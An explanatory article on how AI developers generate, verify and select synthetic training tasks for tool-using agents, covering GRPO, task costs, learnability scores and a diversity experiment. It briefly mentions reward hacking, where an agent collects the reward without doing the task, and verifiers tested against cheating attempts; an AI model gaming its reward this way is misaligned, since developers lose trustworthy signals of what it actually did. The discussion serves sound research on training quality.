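# Generating Synthetic Training Tasks for AI Agents: Diversity, Realism, Learnability and Failure

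## What a training task for an agent is, and how one is generated

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It can run commands, edit files or click through an application, and it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers train agents largely by practice. They give the model a task, let it try, score the result automatically and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This training uses thousands of tasks. Having people write good ones is slow and costs money, so developers increasingly use AI models instead. A synthetic task is one written wholly or largely by a model or a program.

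Models can generate almost any number of such tasks, but it is much harder to generate tasks that differ from one another, resemble the work the agent will later do, and contain something it has yet to learn.

### The parts of a task

In a simple bookkeeping task, a folder holds forty supplier invoices as PDF files and a spreadsheet of the payments a company made up to the end of March. The instruction is to list every invoice still unpaid on 31 March in a file called unpaid.csv, with the supplier's name and the amount owed. The environment is whatever the agent can act on, which here is the folder, a spreadsheet program and a command line. The verifier is a short program that compares unpaid.csv with the correct list of seven invoices after the agent has stopped. It returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

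An instruction, an environment and a verifier together make one task. A rollout is one attempt at the task, from reading the instruction to saving the file, and the pass rate is the share of an agent's rollouts that succeed. Some work has no single right answer. For example, if the instruction asked for a note to the finance director explaining the late payments, a judging model would have to score the note against a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria such as "names all seven invoices" and "gives the correct total".

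People in the field use these words loosely. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026, note that in older reinforcement learning theory the reward is part of the environment and a "task" is only a starting state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), follows the older usage. It defines an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, and observations that reveal only part of the state. Observations are partial in the invoice folder too, since the agent cannot know what an invoice contains until it opens it. Keeping the verifier separate from the environment is more useful for studying how tasks break, because the two break in different ways.

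### How practice changes the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler way to use a task. A developer has a capable model attempt the invoice job several times, discards the failures, and trains the agent to reproduce a rollout that produced the right file, piece by piece. Developers usually filter the rollouts that pass the verifier further before training on them. *Meta-Task* (2026), which describes a generator of command-line tasks, keeps only rollouts that pass every test, then uses a reviewing model to remove those in which code comments gave away the solution or the exchange was too short to teach much.

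Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the failures as well. The most common version for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. On the invoice task it would run like this:

1. The current model attempts the task eight times, each time from a fresh copy of the folder.
2. The verifier scores the eight rollouts. Say two get 1 and six get 0.
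3. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights, making every token (word or piece of a word) in the successful rollouts more probable and every token in the failed ones less so. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy.
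5. The updated model moves on to other tasks, and perhaps meets this one again later.

The older method, PPO, trains a second neural network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead tries the same task many times and uses the group's mean reward as the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question.

If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes training with DAPO, a GRPO variant that accepts only groups containing at least one right and one wrong answer. A broken scorer does more damage than a uniform group. The Agentic AI Foundation's post *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (October 2026), written by the maintainers of a shared interface for environments, describes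 a painting project in which a timeout in the rendering software returned a score of zero. The scorer penalized the model for crashes it had not caused, until a developer excluded those attempts from the group.

SFT needs only one good rollout, so it is the practical choice when a reliable verifier is hard to write or when attempts barely differ. A startup founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer it because large RL systems are hard to build. But stored solutions become less useful as the model changes. *DeepSeekMath* compared training a small model on correct answers sampled from it before training with training it on correct answers sampled from it as it changed. The two methods performed about equally early on, but sampling from the changing model later did clearly better. A task that the agent can attempt afresh is therefore more useful than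 stored solutions to it, provided the task works.

### What tasks cost

Mathematics and programming tasks came first because their answers were easy to check. Barber and Denain found demand growing fastest for enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records, building pivot tables and the invoice job described earlier. Such work has obvious commercial value and often a checkable result, and one founder expected it "to explode this year". It also requires software for the agent to use. Laboratories cannot use a half-trained agent in a customer's accounts, so they buy or build copies of the software.

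Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and said complex software engineering tasks could reach $20,000, though rarely. A replica of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. One such copy can serve hundreds of tasks. These figures are recollections from anonymous buyers and sellers, and the ranges are wide, but both groups gave the same range for tasks. Investors have continued to put money in since then, and *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported one such investment in July.

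Interviewees complained more about quality than about price. "Maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck," one founder told Barber and Denain. Finding experts is manageable, but supervising them and checking their work is hard. Interviewees also worried about reward hacking, where an agent obtains the reward without doing the task, and about making sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". The latter worry suggests that some tasks sold as human work are already partly synthetic.

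Generated tasks are cheaper by a factor of hundreds. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports $0.93 to $1.01 and about 222 seconds per accepted computer-use task. This covers writing and checking tasks for existing applications, so it should be compared with the $200 to $2,000 per task, not with the price of a replica. Ten thousand generated tasks would cost about $10,000, compared with $2 million to $20 million at the higher rate.

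Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) make a serious case in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that this saving is an illusion. They estimated that each task would soon use $480 of computing per training run (64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens), or $2,400 if it were reused in five runs. Spending $100 on a task that will use $2,400 of computing looks foolish if more money would have bought a better task. They predicted that laboratories would move from generated tasks to ones that full-time experts craft over months.

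Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, and the figure was a projection. At the 100,000 tokens per rollout they were seeing at the time, the same calculation gives $480 for all five runs. The assumption that cheap tasks are bad is less convincing. A fixed budget forces a choice between many tasks and good ones when people write them, but price is a much weaker indicator of quality when models do both the writing and the checking. The argument's important point still holds, which is that the real cost of a broken task is the computing it wastes, and this can be as high for a one-dollar task as for a thousand-dollar one.

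### The usual recipe

Most generators follow roughly the same steps, though they differ in the order and in how much they trust each one.

1. Choose a seed, some existing material to start from. For the invoice task it might be a sample ledger or a description of a bookkeeper's duties.
2. Have a model propose a task that the seed suggests.
3. Build the environment. Here a model writes the forty invoices and the payment records, and adds complications such as a part payment or two suppliers with nearly the same name.
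4. Write the verifier, usually along with a reference solution.
5. Let one or more agents attempt the task.
6. Throw out or repair tasks that are broken, trivial or apparently impossible, and remove near-duplicates.

Doing these strictly in order can cause errors, because a model that writes the invoices first and then works out which are unpaid can get the answer wrong. *AutoGym* (2026) therefore starts with a blueprint that specifies the valid solutions, what the environment must contain and how to check the result, before building anything. For the invoices, that means first deciding which seven remain unpaid, then writing the documents to match.

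Checking takes up much of the effort because unchecked output is poor. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined raw model-written web environments and found that an agent could carry out only 48.6% of the tasks within a step limit. Training on them gave weak results because many failures came from the environment rather than the agent.

Two simple checks catch many broken tasks. The reference solution must pass, and doing nothing must fail. According to *Scaling Agentic RL*, Prime Intellect, which sells computing and tools for training, gathered about 365,000 open tasks in July 2026 and began checking them this way. Checks like these cut one collection of software tasks from 4,703 to 2,232, and some of its tasks had counted as solved before anyone changed the code. Much of this material came from real software projects, so these faults are not limited to synthetic tasks.

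Neither test catches a verifier that is too strict. Suppose the invoice verifier expects "Harlow Ltd" and the agent writes "Harlow Limited". The reference solution passes, an empty file fails, and a correct rollout gets zero. Model-written verifiers are often too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks and ran them against 4,993 hidden test cases, including alternative correct solutions and attempts to cheat. The verifiers were consistently better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work, and most of the wrongful rejections the study analysed came from verifiers that rejected every solution tested. When a model tests its own verifier, it tends to use solutions based on the same mistake the verifier makes.

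It therefore helps to let other agents attempt the task. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes a generator that gives each new task to several different open-source agents. A success is evidence that the task is possible, the success rate gives a rough estimate of its difficulty, and the rollouts show whether the verifier scored the attempts sensibly. The generator described in *SKT* (2026) returns tasks for repair if agents pass them too often, with suggestions drawn from the rollouts, and discards any task that has used up its allowed repairs.

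### From written instructions to whole environments

The recipe predates agents. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and asked for new ones. They added a new instruction to the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every existing one on a standard measure of overlap in wording. They ended with 52,445 instructions, and training GPT-3 on its own output raised its score on a test of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. When one of the team checked 200 examples by hand, only 54% were valid in every part. Noisy data could still help a great deal when the model mainly needed to learn to follow instructions.

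A pool of tasks grown from 175 seeds tends to stay close to them. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Chan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by varying who was asking. They showed a model pieces of web text and asked who would be likely to read or write each one, then asked who those people would know. A nurse at a children's hospital, for example, led to a child. After they removed personas that were too similar in wording or meaning, just over a billion remained. When asked for a mathematics problem, a model writes a different one for a linguist than for an accountant. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-7B, on 1.07 million such problems, and it scored 64.9% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 49.6% for the developer's own instruction-trained version.

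All of this was text, and as *AutoGym* points out, whether a problem was hard, or even had an answer, depended on the text and not on anything a program could run. A generator of agent tasks also has to produce a working environment. Prime Intellect's *General Agent*, released in May 2026, sets up task creation as a game between two agents, one of which writes the tasks. The collection of tasks is meant to grow more varied and harder over time. In July, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Echoverse* that bulk generation had moved the bottleneck from the number of environments to what each one contains.

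### Diversity, realism and learnability

Diversity is a property of a whole set of tasks. It is how widely the tasks vary in subject, structure, tools and the skills they require.

Realism is how closely tasks match the work the agent will face in use, including problems such as vague instructions, missing files and software quirks.

Learnability is how much a particular agent can currently gain from practising a task. It changes as the agent improves, and developers often estimate it from the agent's pass rate on the task.

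A set of tasks can have any two of these properties and lack the third. Suppose a developer collects jobs from forty real departments, from payroll to customs forms, and the agent already gets every one right every time. The set is varied and realistic, but GRPO can't use it to improve the agent. Now suppose the developer makes five thousand versions of the invoice job from one wholesaler's actual ledgers, and the agent succeeds about half the time. The work is realistic and the agent has plenty to learn, but it may end up good at one firm's invoices and little else. Or a generator might invent hundreds of different office puzzles, each in a toy application with four buttons and an instruction that names every file. The agent could improve steadily at those and still not know what to do when a real colleague writes "can you sort out the March invoices?"

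Changing one property of a task can also change another. The OpenEnv maintainers cite a set of calendar tasks on which agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instruction gave the exact calendar identifiers, and about 40% when it described the calendars in ordinary language. The more natural wording also left agents much more to learn from the tasks.

Li and colleagues judge that methods for checking correctness are well established, while diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world remain under-researched. *VerifierBench* suggests that correctness checking is less well established than they think. *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to assess some of these neglected qualities. It examined three systems that generate simulated robot tasks, GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA, and scored quality, diversity and generalisation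 separately. For quality, vision and language models judged whether each scene looked like the real world and whether the robot had finished the job. For diversity, the researchers measured how similar the task descriptions were and how badly a model trained on some of the robot's movements predicted the rest. For generalisation, they trained a robot controller on the generated tasks and tested it after changing details such as object colours and starting positions.

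No system did best on everything. GenSim had the most realistic scenes but scored poorly on task completion, and RoboGen showed the reverse pattern. BBSEA had the most varied descriptions, yet controllers trained on its tasks succeeded at none of the altered versions. Controllers trained on RoboGen's tasks also scored zero, partly because all the recorded movements for a task began from the same position. Those trained on GenSim's tasks scored between 0.08 and 0.32, where 1 means success.

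The diversity scores depended heavily on the language model used to compute them. One small model gave BBSEA's descriptions a much higher score than GenSim's, 1.28 to 0.75, while a much larger one gave them nearly equal scores, 0.28 and 0.25. The generalisation scores also need some caution, because Chen and colleagues used one standard learning method without tuning it to any of the three systems. A better-suited method might have produced better results from the same tasks.

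## Learnability: choosing tasks by how often the agent succeeds

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, and the usual way to rank tasks is by p(1−p), where p is the agent's pass rate. This score is zero when the agent always or never succeeds, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) trained language models only on the highest-scoring questions and got better results in fewer training steps. The questions were mathematics problems with no files or tools, but the score depends only on the pass rate, so it works for any task with a pass/fail verifier.

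### What a mixed group is worth

The score is the variance of a pass/fail reward. If a reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its mean is p. Successes lie 1−p above the mean and failures lie p below it, so the average squared distance from the mean is

p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p).

In the earlier invoice example, two successes in eight rollouts give an estimated p of 0.25 and a score of about 0.19.

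If the G rollouts in a GRPO group are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all get the same reward is p^G + (1−p)^G, in which case the group provides no learning signal.

| Pass rate p | p(1−p) | Chance of identical rewards, 8 rollouts | Chance of identical rewards, 64 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 85% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 6% | under 0.1% |
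| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 6% | under 0.1% |

With eight rollouts, a task the agent solves 50% of the time almost always produces a useful comparison, while a task it solves 5% of the time does so only one time in three. Larger groups make hard tasks more likely to produce one, but in this case they take eight times as much compute.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed accept pass rates far below one half. Several wanted a minimum of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Requiring at least one success would reject some tasks by chance. A task with a true pass rate of 2% fails all 64 rollouts about 27% of the time, and all 128 about 8% of the time.

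One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and said that a developer might drop a task once its rate reached about 70%. This doesn't follow from p(1−p), which is the same at 30% and 70%. The preference probably arises because p(1−p) only estimates a task's value for the next update, while over a whole training run a task at 30% has more than twice as much room to improve as a task at 70%.

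### How pass rates displaced regret

The score comes from work on much smaller agents that controlled simulated robots and solved grid puzzles. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) draws on the idea from educational psychology that learners progress fastest on work slightly beyond what they can do reliably. Its full measure is p(p*−p), where p* is the pass rate of the best possible agent. The first factor, p, is the chance of getting a success to learn from, and the second, p*−p, is the room for improvement.

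The derivation assumes a very simple case in which each task is a single choice between two actions, only one of which can succeed, and practice on one task has no effect on the others. The expected progress from one update is 2ηp(1−p/p*), where η is the learning rate. If p* is 1 for every task, choosing the task with the highest p(1−p) gives the most expected progress. The assumption that tasks don't affect each other is awkward, since the point of training on generated tasks is that practice on one should help with others.

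Nobody knows p* in advance, so Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1, reasoning that an ideal agent would solve every task in their pool. They warned that this setting could lead to poor task choices if even the best agent succeeded less than half the time.

Choosing tasks by p(1−p) worked well in the paper's experiments. In one, an agent had to rearrange a grid using simple commands, with 24,000 puzzles to practise on. After a million training steps, the agent that chose puzzles by p(1−p) solved 76% of them, and one that chose at random solved 64%. Choosing by p alone, which favours easy puzzles, reached 11%, and choosing by 1−p alone, which favours hard ones, reached 1%. However, measuring p raised the total to about 34 million steps. Estimating p with a network the agent was already training needed no extra steps and reached 71%.

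Many researchers at the time were choosing tasks by regret, the gap between the best possible agent's result and the current agent's. Regret is useful for avoiding impossible tasks, which have zero regret because the best agent fails them too. But calculating regret requires knowing what the best agent would do, so practical methods used substitutes based on the current agent's predictions of its reward.

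*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two of these substitutes on 2,500 layouts for a simulated robot, spread evenly across pass rates. One did not correlate with p(1−p) and rose slightly with the pass rate, so it tended to favour layouts the robot could already handle. The other correlated weakly with p(1−p), but was so noisy that it also ranked many mastered layouts near the top. The researchers suspected that the robot, which sensed only part of its surroundings, was bad at predicting its own reward.

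Their own method, Sampling for Learnability, tries the agent on thousands of random layouts and keeps those with the highest p(1−p). It then trains the agent on an equal mix of these and new random layouts for a while before choosing again. All the methods did about equally well on the average layout, but agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did better when each agent was judged on its own worst layouts.

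Rutherford and colleagues could calculate true regret as 1−p on layouts they knew to be solvable, and there it did as well as p(1−p). When they included unsolvable layouts, 1−p did poorly because it favoured those layouts. This matters for synthetic tasks because generators routinely produce impossible ones. With a sound verifier, p(1−p) is zero for these tasks, so nobody has to identify them.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted p(1−p) for generated environments, citing these results. But *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduced an estimate of regret that identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimates did, so the problem may have been with those estimates rather than with regret itself.

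### Training only on the most learnable questions

Foster and colleagues gave a more general argument for p(1−p), one that applies to language models. For a small learning rate β, one update improves the expected reward by about β‖∇J‖². Here ∇J is the gradient, the direction and rate at which changing the model's weights raises the reward fastest. For algorithms that subtract the mean reward from each reward, they proved that

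‖∇J‖² ≤ E[‖Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)‖²] × p(1−p).

In this formula, π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the model gives to token aₜ after the text sₜ, and the sum runs over the tokens in an answer. The first term on the right measures how strongly the answer's probability responds to changes in the weights. The proof assumes that the reward arrives only at the end, and that the gradient terms are uncorrelated with the advantages. When the researchers checked their assumptions, the correlations they measured were all smaller than 0.05.

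The result is an upper bound on how much the model can learn from a question in one update. The bound is low when the question's score is near zero, but the model might not learn much from a high-scoring question either. LILO stands for "Learnability Improves LLMs Optimally", but the theorem doesn't prove that the method is optimal. The p(1−p) term also drops out of the bound if the algorithm divides advantages by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does.

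The method itself is short:

1. Draw four times as many questions as the training batch needs. The PPO runs used batches of 64, so this meant 256 questions.
2. Have the current model attempt each question eight times.
3. Calculate p(1−p) from the results.
4. Train on the quarter with the highest scores, reusing the attempts where possible.
5. Repeat with a fresh draw, because the model has changed.

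Foster and colleagues added these steps to PPO, GRPO and VinePPO, a version of PPO that estimates expected reward by sampling extra continuations of an answer. They trained two small models, Rho-Math-1B with PPO and VinePPO, and Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. The three training sets were GSM8K (8,000 school word problems), MATH (12,000 competition problems) and ORZ57K (57,000 questions from several collections). They compared each run with one that used the same algorithm but drew questions at random.

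| Algorithm | Training questions | Test accuracy, random choice | Test accuracy, LILO | Speed-up in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

The speed-up is based on how many steps each version needed to reach the best accuracy achieved with random choice. The gains in final accuracy are small, between 1.6 and 2.7 points, and the researchers lacked the resources for the repeated runs needed for error bars. But the method did better in all five comparisons, and the PPO and VinePPO models also improved on two sets of harder questions they had not trained on. On MATH, the method chose questions with short solutions first and questions with longer ones later, although it had no access to the solutions.

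The extra attempts lengthened a PPO step from 220 seconds to 280, so the 2.5-fold saving in steps on MATH was closer to a twofold saving in time. For agents, the extra attempts would be much more expensive. Trying 256 tasks eight times each takes 2,048 rollouts. At 100,000 tokens per rollout and $15 per million tokens, figures that Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu used for agent tasks, each update would cost about $3,100, compared with $770 for the batch alone.

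Choosing a set of good questions and reusing it for a while, as Sampling for Learnability does, saves money. Foster and colleagues tried this, filling half of each batch from a stored set and the other half at random. The model overfitted to the stored questions when they refreshed the set every 50, 10 or 5 steps, and stopped overfitting only when they refreshed it at every step. The robot experiments could draw on millions of layouts and trained networks of perhaps a million parameters, whereas a language model has a thousand times as many parameters and GSM8K has only 8,000 questions.

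Limited reuse seems safe. *VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also kept a store of high-variance questions but replayed each one at most twice. It made 16 attempts at each question and, after the first 20 steps, kept only questions with 5 to 11 successes. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.4% on five mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 41.8% after ordinary GRPO. The comparison changed both the selection and the store, so it doesn't show how much the store contributed.

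Learnable questions can also run out or stop helping. With VinePPO on GSM8K, accuracy on the training questions approached 95%, and LILO had to search a pool eight times the batch size to find enough learnable ones. Test accuracy stayed below 60%. LILO raised training and test accuracy faster but left the relation between them unchanged. Foster and colleagues also tried LILO on Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already been through heavy reinforcement learning. They found many questions with high learnability scores, but training on them barely improved the model. They suggest the model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones.

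### Predicting a useful task before trying it

All of these methods use rollouts to find out which tasks are worth more rollouts. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) instead trains a second, small model, the Selector, to choose tasks from the question text alone. The Selector learns to predict √(p(1−p)), the standard deviation of the reward.

The square root comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For a single question, the size of the gradient is

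√(p(1−p)) × ‖average direction of successes − average direction of failures‖.

A "direction" here is the change in weights that would make a rollout more probable. Without the division, the first factor would be p(1−p). If pass rates were known exactly, this wouldn't change how tasks rank, because taking a square root preserves order, but it would change the gaps between their scores. A task with a 5% pass rate gets 19% of the maximum score under p(1−p) and 44% under the square root.

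When a predictor is used to choose tasks, it matters whether it predicts the pass rate or the variation in reward within a group of attempts. Suppose two bookkeeping tasks have the same instruction, but one folder contains clean PDFs and the other contains scans the agent can't read. The agent always succeeds at the first and always fails at the second. A predictor that reads only the instruction can't tell them apart, so its best estimate of the pass rate is 0.5 for both. Both tasks then look ideal, even though neither can produce a group with both successes and failures. A predictor trained on the reward variation observed within groups would learn to predict zero for both.

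Mahrooghi and colleagues give a formula for this. If the predictor can't distinguish between a group of tasks, and their true pass rates p have mean μ and variance τ², then the average of p(1−p) across the group is μ(1−μ) − τ². If half the tasks have a pass rate of 10% and half have a pass rate of 90%, μ is 0.5 and τ² is 0.16, so the average score is 0.09 rather than μ(1−μ) = 0.25.

The Selector, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored eight candidate questions at a time and picked the best, but one time in five it picked at random so that results weren't limited to questions it already scored highly. The team trained five models of between 1 and 7 billion parameters on OpenMathReasoning, which has over 3 million problems. All five finished 2.7 to 4.3 points ahead of ordinary GRPO and matched its final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps. Both methods used eight processors in total, with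 one of the eight running the Selector when it was used. For one model, the team repeated the runs with four random seeds. The Selector averaged 44.5% and GRPO 40.3%, with little variation between seeds.

The closest competing method, Prompt Curriculum Learning, predicts each question's pass rate and looks for questions with a rate near one half. It did worse than plain GRPO on four of the five models. On the model whose training the team examined in detail, it kept the average reward closer to 0.5 than Goldilocks did but produced many more groups whose rewards were all identical, as expected from the formula.

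The advantage was smaller on Polaris, a set of about 50,000 problems that models revisit more often. On the largest model, a method that stores past results on each question beat Goldilocks, 38.9% to 36.0%. These results are all from mathematics, whereas an agent task also depends on what is in its environment, which the instruction may not reveal.

### Where the score goes wrong

Pass rates estimated from a few rollouts are noisy. With eight attempts, the standard error at a pass rate of p = 0.5 is about 0.18, so a task that is truly at 50% will often look like 30% or 70%. This hardly changes the task's score, because p(1−p) is nearly flat in the middle. The noise matters more near 0% and 100%. A task at 5%, for example, gets an estimated score of zero two times out of three. To save compute, Foster and colleagues propose starting with only two attempts per question and giving more to those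 that look promising. As they describe it, a question whose first two attempts both pass or both fail scores zero and gets no third attempt. That happens to half of all questions with a true pass rate of 50%. Losing those questions is tolerable with a large pool, but not with a few hundred expensive agent tasks.

An agent may also score 0% on a hard task that it could learn from later. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected some tasks at 0% to become learnable after more training, though one warned that such a task might be impossible unless a person had solved it without help. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) notes that developers routinely discard tasks with pass rates of 0% or 100%. Permanently discarding those at 0% is a mistake. LILO draws from the whole collection at every step, so it can return to a question it skipped earlier. A generator that deletes a task after one screening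 can't do this, even though a success by a stronger model would often have been enough to show that the task was worth keeping.

A pass rate also doesn't show whether a task is worth learning. An agent might succeed half the time at a puzzle that has nothing to do with its future work. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by combining p(1−p) with a measure of how closely the update from one question matches the direction of the updates from the rest of the training set. A model trained on 1,000 questions chosen this way averaged 42.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for training on all 17,000. The method favours questions that are typical of the training set, so it helps only if the training set resembles the agent's future work.

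Many office tasks have no pass rate, because a judging model scores the work against a rubric. The natural extension is to use the variance of the scores, as *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) does for instruction-following. The theorem in *LILO* also covers this case, although Foster and colleagues didn't test it. But a judging model may give the same work different scores, which raises the variance without giving the agent anything to learn.

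As an extreme case, suppose a broken verifier for the invoice task passes half of all rollouts at random. The pass rate is 0.5, so with p* set to 1 the task gets the highest possible score, and fewer than one group in a hundred has identical rewards. Foster and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a question that asks whether a coin has just landed heads or tails. In the formula from *Goldilocks RL*, the first factor is at its maximum while the second is zero, since successful rollouts differ from failed ones only by luck. The original measure, p(p*−p), would give the task a score of zero, because no agent can do better than 50% on it and p* therefore equals p.

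Selecting the highest-scoring tasks then increases the share of broken ones. If 1,000 generated tasks include 50 with coin-flip verifiers, 200 that are sound and of medium difficulty, and 750 that are too easy or too hard, broken tasks make up 5% of the collection but 20% of the 250 with the highest scores. As the agent masters the sound tasks, their scores fall towards zero, while the broken tasks keep their high scores. A generator rewarded for p(1−p) could even learn to write broken tasks.

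Tracking an agent's pass rate during training would expose a task decided by chance, because the rate would never rise. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) defines learnability in roughly this way, by the trend in results on a task as training proceeds. It found that tasks kept much the same classification across separate training runs, first with Qwen models and then with a Llama model. If this holds for agent tasks, developers could measure the trend once on a small model and reuse the result. The Llama results were less conclusive about the benefit for later training.

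Random rewards can appear to improve a model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes GRPO training in which a fair coin decides each reward. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1 whatever the answers were, so their effects should roughly cancel out over many updates. Yet according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

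Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Another is that GRPO's clipping rule reinforces habits the model already had. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against both, finding that clipping provides no useful signal by itself and that the gains also appear outside the Qwen-Math models.

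A rise on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the training tasks. The comparisons in *LILO* and *Goldilocks RL* are more reliable than most, because the runs with random selection used the same models, questions and correct rewards, so any other cause of a rise had the same chance to affect them.

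## Diversity: the DIVE experiment on variety and volume

Tasks chosen by pass rate can still all be of one kind, such as web searches. In *DIVE* (March 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a task generator that draws on hundreds of tools, then compared the effects of making a training set more varied and making it bigger. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a drug-database search or a routine that computes a protein's weight.

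### Running the tools before writing the question

Many generators write a question first and then check whether the tools can answer it. This gets harder as the tools become more varied, because a model that has only read a tool's documentation may ask for data the tool doesn't hold. DIVE reverses the order:

1. The team collected public databases and software libraries, tested them, and kept 373 tools: 169 for finance, 89 for medicine, 61 for biology, 50 for academic research and 4 general ones. About 80% retrieve information and the rest process it.
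2. They gathered about 5,000 specific seeds per domain, such as the cancer drug erlotinib, and 3,000 questions from 22 existing benchmarks to serve as examples of form.
3. For each new task, a program randomly draws a seed, 15 to 50 suitable tools and three to five example questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 researches the seed with the real tools for up to six steps, and the program stores every call and result.
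5. The same model writes a question and a short answer that the stored results support.
6. Steps 4 and 5 run twice more, each time starting from the current question, gathering more evidence and making the question harder.

One medical task asks, among other things, for the difference between a diabetes drug's two tablet strengths. The generator had already found tablets of 5 mg and 15 mg, so it could record 10 mg as the answer. An agent that attempts the task gets the same tools, so it can find the same facts. Checking is simple because two models only have to compare the agent's short answer with the stored one, and both must accept it. People audited 200 of these judgements and agreed with all of them.

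The stored calls show that the facts were available, but not that the question has only one answer or that the model combined the facts correctly. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model than the one the team trained, solved only 41% of a sample of third-round tasks. Some of the tasks it failed were probably hard and others faulty, and the filter for SFT data discards both kinds. Tasks built on live data can also expire. One task identifies a Stanford researcher partly by "exactly 260 publications cited at least 10 times each", which will stop being true as citations accumulate. People are also unlikely to ask that question at work.

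### More kinds of task or more tasks

The main experiment used SFT to train Qwen3-8B on successful rollouts from GPT-OSS-120B. One series of runs kept the training set at 12,000 rollouts and expanded the tools from finance alone to all four specialist domains. Another used only web-research tasks with two tools, search and browse, and increased the set from 12,000 rollouts to 48,000. A third kept the finance tools and made the same increase in volume, drawing new combinations of those tools. Every run lasted 300 training steps.

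The team tested the models on nine benchmarks, one of which gives two scores. The average below is the plain mean of all ten scores. GAIA tests web research, MedAgentBench uses a simulated medical records system, and SWE-bench Verified requires fixes to real software.

| Training data | Rollouts | Average | GAIA | MedAgentBench | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Qwen3-8B) | – | 14.2 | 22.4 | 38.4 | 10.8 |
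| Web research | 12,000 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 22.9 | 4.4 |
| Web research | 48,000 | 22.7 | 47.8 | 29.7 | 4.2 |
| Finance | 12,000 | 21.9 | 32.0 | 38.8 | 10.9 |
| Finance | 48,000 | 27.0 | 47.0 | 42.0 | 11.5 |
| Four domains | 12,000 | 29.9 | 50.5 | 47.6 | 12.5 |
| Four domains | 48,000 | 31.8 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 13.2 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the comparison with web research, where quadrupling the data added only 1.2 points. The finance runs are a fairer comparison because they start from the same 12,000 rollouts as the variety runs. Quadrupling the finance data added 5.1 points, while spreading the original amount across four domains added 8.0. Variety still helped more than volume, but by a smaller margin. Once the data covered four domains, quadrupling it added only 1.9 points.

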